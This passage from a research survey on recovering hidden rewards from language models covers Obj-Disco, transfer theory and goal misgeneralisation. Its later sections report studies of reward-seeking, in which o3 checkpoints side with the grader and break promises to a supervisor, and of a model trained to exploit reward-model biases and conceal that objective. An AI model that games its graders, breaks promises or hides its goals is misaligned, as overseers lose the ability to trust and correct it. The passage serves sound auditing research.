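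The features therefore caused much of the change in behaviour, but an auditor who looked only at the ones that grew most would conclude that the reward favoured formatting, and could miss that it also required a correct answer. The base model could already solve many of the problems, so early training mostly changed how it presented its answers.

Du and colleagues also found features that mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing them from the trained model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 36% to 24%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Boosting the arithmetic features in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added in that comparison. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the features that grew were again mostly about formatting, but the tests of causation were inconclusive.

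## Describing the reward as a list of plain-language objectives

A developer who owns a reward model can get a score for any text but may still not know what the scores depend on. Obj-Disco, a method by Chen and colleagues, describes a reward as a short weighted list of phrases, such as "increase response length and verbosity". They posted it in February 2026 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that year.

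Obj-Disco fits the reward's own scores and uses checkpoints, so it explains a reward that the user can already query. IRL methods such as that of Bou and colleagues instead infer a reward from outputs alone. Using the scores removes the ambiguity about the reward's scale and its constant for each prompt, but the phrases may still describe the reward incorrectly.

### How Obj-Disco builds the list

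Each objective is a phrase with a scoring function $r_i$, which rates from 0 to 1 how well a response fits the phrase. A language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, acts as the judge that gives these ratings. The list then approximates the true reward as a weighted sum:

$$R^*(x,y) \approx c + \sum_{i} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0$$

The weights can't be negative, so a penalty for rudeness would have to appear as a reward for avoiding rudeness. The user chooses the maximum number of objectives, and the method adds them one at a time:

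1. Sample 100 prompts, and measure how badly the current list predicts the reward of each checkpoint's responses. Keep the 25 prompts with the largest average error.
2. Show a language model the responses to three of these prompts at a time, in training order, and ask it for two objectives that would explain the changes. Repeat for the other prompts.
3. Have the judge score responses on each proposed objective, and fit the weights on all checkpoints except the last. Keep the objective that gives the smallest error on the last checkpoint.
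4. Check that different judges give similar scores for the objective, and that its average score follows a predictable trend during training, such as a straight line or a curve that levels off. Discard it if it fails either check.
5. Return to the first step.

Suppose a reward model scores responses to three prompts, one from early in training and one from late in training for each:

| Response | True reward | Detail | Permissiveness | Estimate from detail alone | Estimate from both |
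|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe, early | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Bread recipe, late | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Job advice, early | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Job advice, late | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Burglary question, early | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Burglary question, late | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

With "give more detail" as the only objective, the best fit is 0.88 + 2.6 × detail. Its largest error is on the burglary question, so the next round would show the language model the responses to that question. If the model then proposes "be more permissive about illegal acts", the best fit becomes 1 + 2 × detail + 1 × permissiveness, which matches every score. The weight on detail falls from 2.6 to 2 because in the first fit it included part of the reward for permissiveness. An incomplete list can therefore produce misleading weights even for the objectives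 that belong on it.

### What the intermediate checkpoints add

Checkpoints show the order in which behaviours appeared, which comparing only the first and last models can't show. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two training runs in which a model played the negotiation game Diplomacy. Both runs earned similar rewards until the ninth batch of games, but from the sixth batch the model in the successful run increasingly made correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, while the other model did not.

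Chen and colleagues tested whether intermediate checkpoints help by giving Obj-Disco only the first and last models. In an experiment with a known reward, models retrained on the resulting lists often earned less of that reward than models retrained on the full method's lists. In a search for unintended objectives, the reduced version succeeded in one of four trials, compared with three of four for the full method. These trials are too few to show much, because even if the extra checkpoints made no difference, four successes in eight trials would split at least this unevenly about half the time. The reduced version's lists also included "increase explicitness in addressing sensitive topics" in one trial and "decrease cautiousness and safety-oriented disclaimers" in another, so a slightly looser standard would have counted two successes.

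Pooling checkpoints can also produce misleading weights, because the average reward rises during training and anything else that rises will correlate with it. Suppose responses contain more bulleted lists as training goes on. A fit across checkpoints may give bulleted lists a positive weight even if, at every checkpoint, responses with lists earn no more reward than responses without them. The trend check doesn't help, because it favours behaviours that change steadily.

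Yan and colleagues found a real example of this. Their reward gave 0.02 for each message sent during part of the game, and the model learned to send duplicate messages. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which added no reward. Subtracting each checkpoint's average from both the rewards and the judge's scores would remove correlations that arise only because those averages rise or fall together across checkpoints.

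### Searching for an unintended objective

Chen and colleagues tried Obj-Disco on a public reward model for helpfulness. They used the reward model to tune Qwen3-4B on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset, where many prompts invite harmful answers and a reward for helpfulness could easily encourage bad behaviour. Nobody had planted a particular objective, whereas *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit reward-model biases and conceal this.

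One list contained three objectives: specific and clear practical advice (weight 0.35), length and verbosity (0.27), and "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08). The researchers ran 34 trials of each method and had another language model decide whether each list contained a misaligned objective.

| Method | Trials that found a misaligned objective |
|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 58.8% |
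| Obj-Disco choosing from 15 fixed objectives | 44.1% |
| Obj-Disco with randomly chosen prompts | 32.4% |
| Obj-Disco choosing from 3 fixed objectives | 23.5% |
| Iter-Filter: propose many objectives, then discard those that fail the checks | 20.6% |
| Zero-Shot: propose the whole list at once | 0% |

Obj-Disco clearly did better than the two main baselines, Iter-Filter and Zero-Shot. Its lead over the 15 fixed objectives could be due to chance (p = 0.33), and the benefit of choosing prompts with large errors is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). The paper calls the fixed objectives "manually-curated", but according to its appendix, they came from repeatedly sampling a few prompts, proposing objectives and filtering them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how Obj-Disco would do against a checklist written by safety experts.

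A follow-up experiment makes it less likely that the high detection rate comes from a tendency to propose alarming objectives whatever the reward. In one trial, Obj-Disco had found "increase detail and elaboration in illegal activity descriptions". Chen and colleagues replaced this with an objective to reduce help with illegal or harmful acts, retrained the model on the corrected list, and ran Obj-Disco ten more times. None of the new lists contained a misaligned objective. If the detection rate were still 58.8%, this would happen in about one in 7,000 sets of ten runs. The researchers also read responses from the original tuned model to confirm that the behaviours were there.

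A single run is still unreliable, since about two in five miss the problem. Runs can also give different impressions. Another list from the same case study included "reduce explicit endorsement of illegal or harmful activities", with a weight of 0.03. A model could discuss crime more freely while endorsing it less, but a developer who saw only this phrase might conclude that the reward was making the model safer. Running the method many times and looking for recurring objectives would be more reliable than trusting one list.

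### Whether a high reward ratio shows that the list is right

The main evidence for the lists comes from a retraining test, which Chen and colleagues score by comparing average true rewards:

$$\text{Model-Fit} = \frac{\text{average true reward of the model tuned on the list}}{\text{average true reward of the model tuned on the true reward}}$$

Obj-Disco reached a ratio of more than 90% in all the main experiments, which used both known lists of objectives and trained reward models. But the ratio credits the list with reward that the base model already earned, so it doesn't support the conclusion in Chen and colleagues' plain-language summary that the explanations captured "over 90% of what the original scoring system was incentivizing".

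*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports average rewards before and after PPO for three tasks, which show how much this can matter. The last column applies the Model-Fit formula to the model before PPO, as if that model had been tuned on a list of objectives.

| Task | Reward before PPO | Reward after PPO | Ratio with no tuning at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 4.4 | 5.5 | 80% |
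| Technical questions | 0.05 | 0.74 | 7% |
| General questions | −0.45 | 0.25 | −180% |

On the dialogue task, a ratio of 90% would mean a reward of 4.95, which reflects only half of PPO's improvement over the untuned model. Adding 10 to every reward would raise the untuned model's ratio to 93%, even though adding a constant doesn't change the result of ideal tuning. Beigi and colleagues avoid both problems for IR³ by reporting the share of the improvement that retraining reproduces.

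Even that share can be high when the list is wrong. Singhal and colleagues replaced a learned reward with one based only on length, which peaked at a chosen target length. In simulated human comparisons, the resulting dialogue model beat the untuned model 64% of the time, against 63% for the model tuned on the learned reward. For general questions, the figures were 56% and 58%. Length explained most of what the learned reward had taught these models, but you couldn't tell from the win rates alone whether a model had been rewarded for length or for good answers.

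*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a more extreme case from mathematics, in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its accuracy on one benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and researchers disagree about the cause. Retraining tests on some base models therefore need a control with random rewards or irrelevant objectives. The baselines in Chen and colleagues' experiments partly serve as this control, and Zero-Shot lists sometimes came close to Obj-Disco's ratio.

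A more direct test is to compare the list with a known reward. In one dialogue experiment, the true reward gave equal weight to thoroughness, ethics and clarity. Obj-Disco's first three objectives were completeness and detail, avoiding harmful suggestions, and clarity and precision. When the researchers allowed five objectives, the method added empathy and personalised follow-up questions, which weren't part of the true reward. The researchers recommend stopping when a new objective barely reduces the error. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was favourable because the true reward was a weighted sum of a language model's scores for three phrases. A trained reward model may not have such a simple structure.

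### What people could learn from the lists

Obj-Disco also gives users example prompts with the responses from successive checkpoints, to show what each phrase means in practice. It chooses examples whose scores closely follow the overall trend. To encourage a variety of subjects, it counts the examples from each subject as the square root of their number, so two from one subject count as 1.41 and two from different subjects count as 2.

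Twenty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at sets of four such examples and chose the matching objective from four options. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They were right 39.9% of the time with Obj-Disco's examples and 25.5% with random ones. Even with Obj-Disco's examples, people chose wrongly in most cases, although the researchers had asked for incorrect options unrelated to the true objective.

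In a second study, 16 people saw a response from the original tuned model and picked the most similar of four alternatives.

| Source of the response | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Model tuned on Obj-Disco's list | 35.6% |
| Model tuned on Zero-Shot's list | 27.1% |
| Base model | 20.6% |
| Model tuned on Iter-Filter's list | 16.7% |

Obj-Disco's lead is statistically significant but much less impressive than a ratio above 90%. Chen and colleagues present this lead as evidence that the objectives cause the model's behaviour, but it shows only that tuning on the list produces somewhat similar responses, which a different list might also do.

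### Dependence on model judges

Language models propose the objectives, write the scoring rubrics and examples, and give the scores. A weight therefore describes how the reward relates to the judge model's interpretation of a phrase. If the judge gives long answers high scores for detail, a reward for length could appear in the list as a reward for detail. In a third study, 15 people scored responses using the same kind of instructions as the judge. Their scores correlated at 0.497 with the judge's, so each set accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

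The automatic checks are too lenient to catch much of this. One check compares GPT-4o-mini's scores for an objective with the average of scores from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same scores both times, the measured difference is half the disagreement between the two models, so the limit of 0.15 allows them to differ by 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trend check allows an average squared error of 0.12, equivalent to missing the average score by about 0.35.

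People may also find a description convincing when it contains little information. In the Diplomacy study, three experts rated a language model's summaries for helpfulness and gave them an average of 0.90 out of 1. But only 3 of the 14 summaries significantly helped other language models tell early games from late ones. The test used short extracts, which put broad descriptions of strategy at a disadvantage. Still, the result supports Chen and colleagues' decision to select objectives by how well they predict the reward instead of how plausible they sound.

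Rewriting responses tests a description more directly. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose features that a reward model might favour, then makes small edits to responses that add or remove each feature and measures how the reward changes. The two versions are otherwise similar, so this largely avoids confusing a rewarded feature with behaviours that merely rose alongside it during training. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also uses such counterfactual tests to filter its explanations.

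Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B, a larger relative of reward models that Chen and colleagues studied, often preferred answers with three spaces between words. It also scored answers about fictitious events 2.5 points higher, on average, when they included invented details. Its preferences depended on the subject, with list form raising the reward by 2.30 for how-to questions but by only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts. A list of objectives from Obj-Disco likewise describes the reward on the prompts used to build it.

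The rewriting method doesn't need a tuned model or checkpoints, but it can find biases that a tuned model never learns, such as a preference for triple spaces, which the model hardly ever writes. Obj-Disco would probably miss this bias because it proposes objectives from text that the checkpoints wrote.

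## How close the recovered rewards came and whether they transfer

Most of the studies report success, but they measured it in such different ways that the results in this table can't be ranked.

| Study | Access needed | Largest model | True reward | Measure of success | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Activations | 160M | Sentiment ratings of words | Rank correlation with the ratings | At most 0.09, though most signs were right |
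| Hamidieh and colleagues | Probabilities from several tuned copies | 0.6B | Mixtures of known reward models | Share of PPO's reward gain | 78–108% |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Outputs, features and toxicity labels | 410M | Toxicity classifier | Accuracy on labelled comments | About 85% |
| Patel and colleagues | Outputs and features, with optional labels | 410M | Toxicity classifier | AUC and distance from the true reward | AUC up to 0.92, but text and table disagree on the distance |
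| Bou and colleagues | Outputs and features | 8B | Toxicity classifier; helpfulness model | Pairwise accuracy | 77%; 73% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Outputs | 7B | Five public reward models | Rank correlation; share of reward gain after retraining | 0.81–0.89; 94% on average |
| Chen and colleagues | Checkpoints and reward scores | 4B in the safety case study | Known objectives; public reward models | Reward after retraining, relative to the original | Over 90%, including what the base model already earned |

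Accuracy on labelled comments measures how well a reward matches the human labels, not the hidden reward. Even agreement with the hidden reward can be misleading. In Joselowitz and colleagues' experiments, the reward recovered from the 410M model agreed with the hidden reward on 72.0% of comments, but a failed reward that classified every comment as harmless still agreed on 64.2%, because the hidden reward also classified most comments as harmless.

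Correlation with the true reward is a more direct measure, and Beigi and colleagues have the strongest results on it. They also tested five different rewards, which makes a lucky match less likely. However, a correlation covers only the texts in the sample. Retraining can expose errors on other texts, because it pushes the new model toward whatever text scores highly. Beigi and colleagues also report a win rate near 50% between the retrained and original models, but this shows only that a judge found them about equally good.

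It isn't clear whether larger models make recovery easier. Bou and colleagues got mixed results. Patel and colleagues got better results as models grew to 360 million parameters but slightly worse ones at 410 million, so they did not claim a general trend.

### A reward for politeness that ranks 90% of pairs correctly

Suppose a developer tunes a model to avoid harmful replies. A researcher collects 1,000 pairs in which the tuned model's reply is always harmless and the base model's is always harmful. The recovered reward gives 1 point to any polite reply and 0 to any curt or rude one, whatever the content.

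| Tuned model's reply | Base model's reply | Pairs | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | Rude, harmful answer | 880 | 880 |
| Curt refusal | Polite, harmful answer | 80 | 0 |
| Polite refusal | Polite, harmful answer | 40 | 20, if ties count as half |

The recovered reward ranks 900 of the 1,000 pairs correctly. If the true reward is 1 for a harmless reply and 0 for a harmful one, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.80 over all 2,000 replies, close to the lowest in Beigi and colleagues' experiments. Neither figure reveals the mistake, because politeness and harmlessness nearly always occur together in these replies.

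New prompts can separate the two properties:

| Prompt | Harmless reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a one-word answer on whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia | A bare "no" | A cheerful "certainly" |
| Asks formally and courteously for help with insurance fraud | A curt refusal | Gracious, detailed help |
| Asks for a blunt opinion on stopping heart medicine without seeing a doctor | A rude warning not to | Warm encouragement |

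The recovered reward scores the harmful reply higher on all three prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the true reward can still run such prompts through the model before and after tuning. If tuning made curt refusals more common and made polite but harmful answers rarer, a reward for politeness can't explain the change.

Retraining would probably expose the flaw in this reward too, provided the researcher measured harm. The base model's polite replies in the sample were all harmful, so rewarding politeness would make polite, harmful replies more common. But if most of the base model's polite replies had been harmless, retraining on the same reward would have made the model safer, and the reward would have passed the test.

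### Side effects of tuning

Even if tuning made a model more polite, the developer may not have rewarded politeness. A reward fitted to pairs of tuned and base outputs can pick up any consistent difference between the models, including length, formatting, frequently used phrases and damage from training. For example, Bou and colleagues note that their smallest model moved unusually far from its base model during tuning and may have changed too much. A reward recovered from its outputs could reflect some of that excess change.

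Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose of the audit. An audit of how tuning changed a model should find an unplanned tendency to give long answers, but an auditor trying to learn what reward the developer used could mistake that tendency for part of it.

Researchers can remove some side effects by design. For example, Bou and colleagues used 20-token responses, which left little room for differences in length. Researchers could also have a third model rewrite all the responses in one style before fitting the reward. The remaining differences would mostly be in content, but the rewriting might also soften the toxic text they want to study.

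### Controls that would separate recovery from ordinary classification

Human labels may account for much of the success that Joselowitz and colleagues report, so the most useful control would be a classifier trained directly on toxicity labels, with the same features and number of examples. None of the three toxicity studies reports this comparison. Bou and colleagues use a toxicity classifier as a baseline, but only for finding planted keywords.

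Researchers could also fit a reward to pairs of outputs from two models without RLHF, such as two copies fine-tuned on the same examples with different random seeds. This reward should have little to do with toxicity. If it still penalised toxic text strongly, the signal must have come from the labels or the selection of pairs. The failed tuning runs of Joselowitz and colleagues come closest to this control, although a difference in training text may explain why recovery failed there. Patel and colleagues reduced the share of pairs that contrast toxic with non-toxic text, but this is only a partial control because the outputs still came from an RLHF-tuned model.

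A third control is a *true reward that departs from common sense*, so that a researcher couldn't get the answer from human labels or their own expectations. Suppose the reward gives 4 points for the word "heron", $\beta$ is 1, and the base model uses the word in one response out of 10,000. A perfectly tuned model would use it in about 54 out of 10,000. In 20,000 pairs, the word would appear in about 2 of the base model's responses and 109 of the tuned model's.

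A simple word count would reveal this difference, but pairwise accuracy would not, because a recovered reward that ignored herons would score only about 0.3 percentage points lower. To test whether a method had recovered the reward, the researcher would have to score otherwise identical sentences with and without the word "heron".

The main toxicity, sentiment and helpfulness experiments use rewards that a person could easily guess. Beigi and colleagues go further by studying long-windedness and excessive refusal, although these are well-known side effects of RLHF. Hamidieh and colleagues use less obvious rewards, such as noun density, but do not test whether an outsider could identify them.

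This control matters for real audits because the auditor has to choose the prompts. Joselowitz and colleagues recommend testing a closed model with prompts that capture the property of interest. An auditor who suspects toxicity can do that, but one who doesn't know that the developer rewarded text about herons probably won't include prompts about birds.

### When recovered rewards transfer in theory

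In IRL research, transfer usually means using a reward recovered in one environment to train an agent in another with different rules. Potential shaping can make transfer fail. In a maze where the only way to the goal is around the left side of a wall, a recovered reward might give points for moving left as well as for reaching the goal, without changing the best route. If the opening then moves to the right, the points for moving left lead the agent into a dead end.

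Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for this problem. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from a learner's, while the learner tries to fool it. The classifier uses a score of the form

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

where $s$ is the current situation, $a$ the action, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The function $h$ is meant to absorb the shaping, which leaves $g$ as the reward. Fu and colleagues proved that if the true reward depends only on the situation, a recovered reward with the same restriction transfers to any rules. Their proof requires all situations to be *linked*. Two situations are linked directly if a single earlier situation can lead to either in one step, and indirectly through a chain of such links.

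In a maze experiment like the one above, only this restricted reward consistently led the agent to the goal after the opening moved. In a harder test, the researchers recovered a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs. Training the disabled robot on the recovered reward gave a score of 130, compared with 316 for the true reward and −59 for reusing a copy of the original behaviour.

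Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied recovering rewards from a limited number of demonstrations. In one of their examples, an expert's actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and almost none in another. A reward with the opposite sign to the true one explains the behaviour of both experts almost perfectly, but it leads to poor results in an environment where actions matter.

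They proved that a reward recovered from two experts transfers to any environment if the experts' own environments differ enough and both experts are close to optimal under that reward. With one expert, the loss in a new environment is at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\; D^2\sin^2\theta\right\}$$

Here $\hat\varepsilon$ measures how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward, and $\theta$ measures the difference between the two environments' rules. $D$ is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the problem. A reward recovered from one expert is therefore guaranteed to transfer only to similar environments.

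### What the theory implies for text

Text generation always follows the same rules, so $\theta$ is zero and the second term in the bound disappears. The maze problem therefore doesn't arise for single responses. It could arise for agents, because a website or another program may react differently after an update.

The first term is still a problem, because the bound assumes that the expert reaches every situation with some minimum probability. With the usual randomness bonus, the bound on the loss grows with the inverse square of that probability, which is tiny for a language model because it almost never produces most possible texts. The bound also contains the number of actions raised to a power that grows with the length of the task. With 50,000 tokens and an effective length of 100 steps, that factor alone exceeds $10^{470}$. A bound that large is useless as a guarantee, but it describes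 the worst case, and real transfer could be much better.

Fu and colleagues' linking condition also fails for text. "The cat sat" and "The cat ran" are linked because both can follow "The cat", but no chain of links connects either to "A dog barked". Making the reward depend only on the text so far therefore doesn't determine how to divide it among tokens. This doesn't matter if the new model is tuned on the total reward for each response, because the shaping cancels.

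Neither paper covers moving the reward to a different base model, the change that matters most for language models. According to the formula for perfect tuning, a reward that was correct for every response, up to a constant for each prompt, would work for any base model. But a recovered reward can be badly wrong about responses that the original base model rarely produces.

In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ equals 1. Suppose the base model also writes a response D once in 10,000 samples, and the recovered reward gives D a 3 when its true reward is 0. If the same base model were retrained on the recovered reward, it would still write D less than 0.1% of the time, so the result of the retraining test would look almost perfect.

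Suppose a second base model writes A, B, C and D with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 15% and 30%. Perfect tuning on the true reward would lower the probability of D to 13%, but tuning on the recovered reward would raise it to 75% because of an error that was invisible in the first model.

### Evidence from other models, tasks and languages

The three toxicity studies seem to retrain only the original base models. Joselowitz and colleagues write that their rewards can fine-tune "new LLMs", but in their experiments they retrain the same two models. These tests show that a reward is useful for repeating the original tuning on similar prompts, which is easier than applying it to other models or prompts. Patel and colleagues could have easily tested a different model, because they represent text with a separate encoder that works on any model's outputs.

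Patel and colleagues trained a reward on one kind of toxicity, such as identity attacks, and tested it on the others. The reward learned from identity attacks worked well on obscene text, but threats had the least in common with the other kinds. Shared swear words might explain much of the successful transfer, since a threat can be made in ordinary language.

Some training methods do move a reward between models, using the log-probability ratio. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) calculates the ratio from a small model before and after tuning, then uses it as the reward for a stronger model. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea to flow models, which generate data by gradually transforming random noise. It combines the small pair with a larger model from the same family without training the larger one. For text, the equivalent would be

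$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{large}}(y|x)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{small, base}}(y|x)}$$

If the small model was tuned perfectly, this gives exactly the same result as perfectly tuning the large model on the same reward with the same $\beta$. However, these methods aim to produce a better model, not to identify a hidden reward. An improvement in the large model would show that the ratio contains something useful, but it could come from only part of the reward.

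A test by Lin and colleagues suggests more directly that a reward may transfer poorly to another model's responses. Their implicit reward from Gemma 2B was less accurate than the explicit one on responses from versions of Llama 3 8B. The implicit reward came from a model tuned with DPO on known preferences, so recovering a hidden reward from a PPO-tuned model could be harder still.

Changing the language makes transfer harder. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) uses the ratio from a DPO-tuned model, minus a length penalty, to score responses in several languages. One version scores each response in its original language, and another translates it into English first. Translation brings the text closer to what an English reward can score, but it may also remove differences in tone that should affect the score.

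*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how hard transfer can be even when researchers have the original preference labels. Ordinary reward models trained on English comparisons of Reddit answers were 57% to 68% accurate on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese, compared with 51% to 60% for the base language model. The English training made no difference on science questions in Korean, but it raised accuracy from 51% to 68% on requests for simple explanations in Chinese. A recovered reward would also have errors from the recovery itself.

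## Whether a recovered reward can show what training instilled

Most tests of a language model start from a suspected fault. To test for flattery, for example, someone writes prompts that invite it and counts how often the model flatters. A recovered reward assigns a score to any text, so an auditor can score thousands of replies without suspecting a particular fault, then read the highest-scoring ones, including kinds that nobody thought to test for. Bou and colleagues add a measure of uncertainty, meant to flag unreliable scores, and a retraining check. They contrast their approach with training on verifiable rewards, such as whether an answer is correct, which makes the reward less subjective but doesn't show what objectives the model has internalised.

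There is some evidence that a recovered reward can show what training instilled. Chen and colleagues' Obj-Disco found misaligned objectives that nobody had planted, although it used the reward's own scores. The evidence for the uncertainty measure is weaker, because Bou and colleagues' planted-keyword test may only show that the measure detects unusual text.

But an auditor usually wants to know what a model will do in situations nobody has sampled. That depends on the goals the model learned, which can differ from the training reward even if the auditor recovers that reward perfectly.

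### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a classic example by Langosco and colleagues. An agent in a video game earned a reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to run right, although the reward was only for the coin. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

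An auditor who applies IRL to recordings of the training levels can't distinguish a reward of 10 for touching the coin from a reward of 10 for reaching the right-hand end, however many recordings they have, because both rewards give every run the same score. Recordings with the coin in the middle could distinguish them, and would favour the reward for reaching the end, which is the agent's goal but not the reward used in training.

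Training can also instil traits that the reward never targeted. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average is

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$$

where $z$ is the strength of the trait in a response and $w$ is the response's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose half of a base model's answers are correct, and it sounds confident in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It then sounds confident 40% of the time. If a reward for correctness raises the share of correct answers to 90%, the model will sound confident 56% of the time, although the reward ignored tone. A recovered reward based on features that can't detect correctness would give credit for confidence instead. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments with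 GRPO, estimates from the equation closely tracked the measured changes in traits.

### When a model's goal is to please its grader

For a language model, the equivalent of running right may be aiming for a high score from the *grader*, the automated process that evaluates its outputs. A model could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call the second tendency *reward-seeking*.

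Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a model can seek reward and still behave as intended. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat to make its code pass the tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably catch it.

Ordinary outputs can't reveal a reward-seeking model as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because a well-intentioned model can write the same text with the same probabilities. An IRL method would then receive the same pairs from both models and return the same reward.

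Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the information a model had about its grader, which they call its beliefs:

1. Generate about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers, which describe a grader that rewards one option. Generate a similar number in which another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
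3. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they choose each option.

The documents describe only what each party prefers, not how AI models respond, so they contain no responses for a model to imitate. The second party is necessary because a model might otherwise infer that users like whatever the grader likes. In an early trial with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured a coding style and reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law.

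Most of the experiments used trivial preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. To validate the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

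They then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

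Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. Swapping the preferences changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 at the early checkpoint and 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it much more honest when they said the grader wanted honesty but the leadership didn't.

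A recovered reward has no input for such beliefs, because it scores only a prompt and a response. A reward fitted to the late checkpoint's ordinary outputs would not have predicted the fall to 9%. Reading the model's written reasoning might have been more useful. In tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints discussed their grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but a model can act on such beliefs without writing about them.

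Other models may not show the same tendency. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a possible explanation for the trend in o3. Its mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

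For example, suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If they all use a single environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced in every round. If the rounds are split evenly across 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced in just 10 rounds, but a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis, that enough extra variety in training can make reward-seeking reasoning dominant by the end even if it is rarer at the start. This matters because developers are making training more varied. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 learned from maths and coding problems with verifiable answers, and labs have since expanded the range of tasks.

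If the prediction is right, reward recovery becomes less informative as training becomes more varied. An auditor might recover a different reward for each kind of task and miss the single strategy behind the model's behaviour on all of them.

### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

An unwanted goal may also appear only on rare prompts. Patel and colleagues fitted their rewards to 20,000 pairs per model family. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 prompts has an 18% chance of including at least one on which it misbehaves. A single pair among 20,000 would have little effect on the recovered reward.

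In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks (not the Marks who ran the sentiment experiments), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a goal that a model had learned to conceal. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong, and lower scores to responses that advise seeing a doctor.

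The researchers then used example responses and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five, which this later training had never rewarded. When a prompt included a news article about a new flaw, such as high ratings for unnecessary code blocks, the model sometimes exploited that too. It had learned a general objective of doing whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

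Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model:

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
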